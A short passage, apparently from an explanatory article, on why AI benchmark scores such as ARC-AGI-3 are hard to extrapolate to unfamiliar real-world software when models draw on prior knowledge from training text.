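Like the ImageNet photographs used for robots, this prior knowledge helps in practice but makes test scores harder to extrapolate. A model may do well in a new shop because its training text described thousands of shops, and still fail in a company's internal software that nobody has described in public. ARC-AGI-3 scores leave much uncertainty about how a model would do in such software, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.
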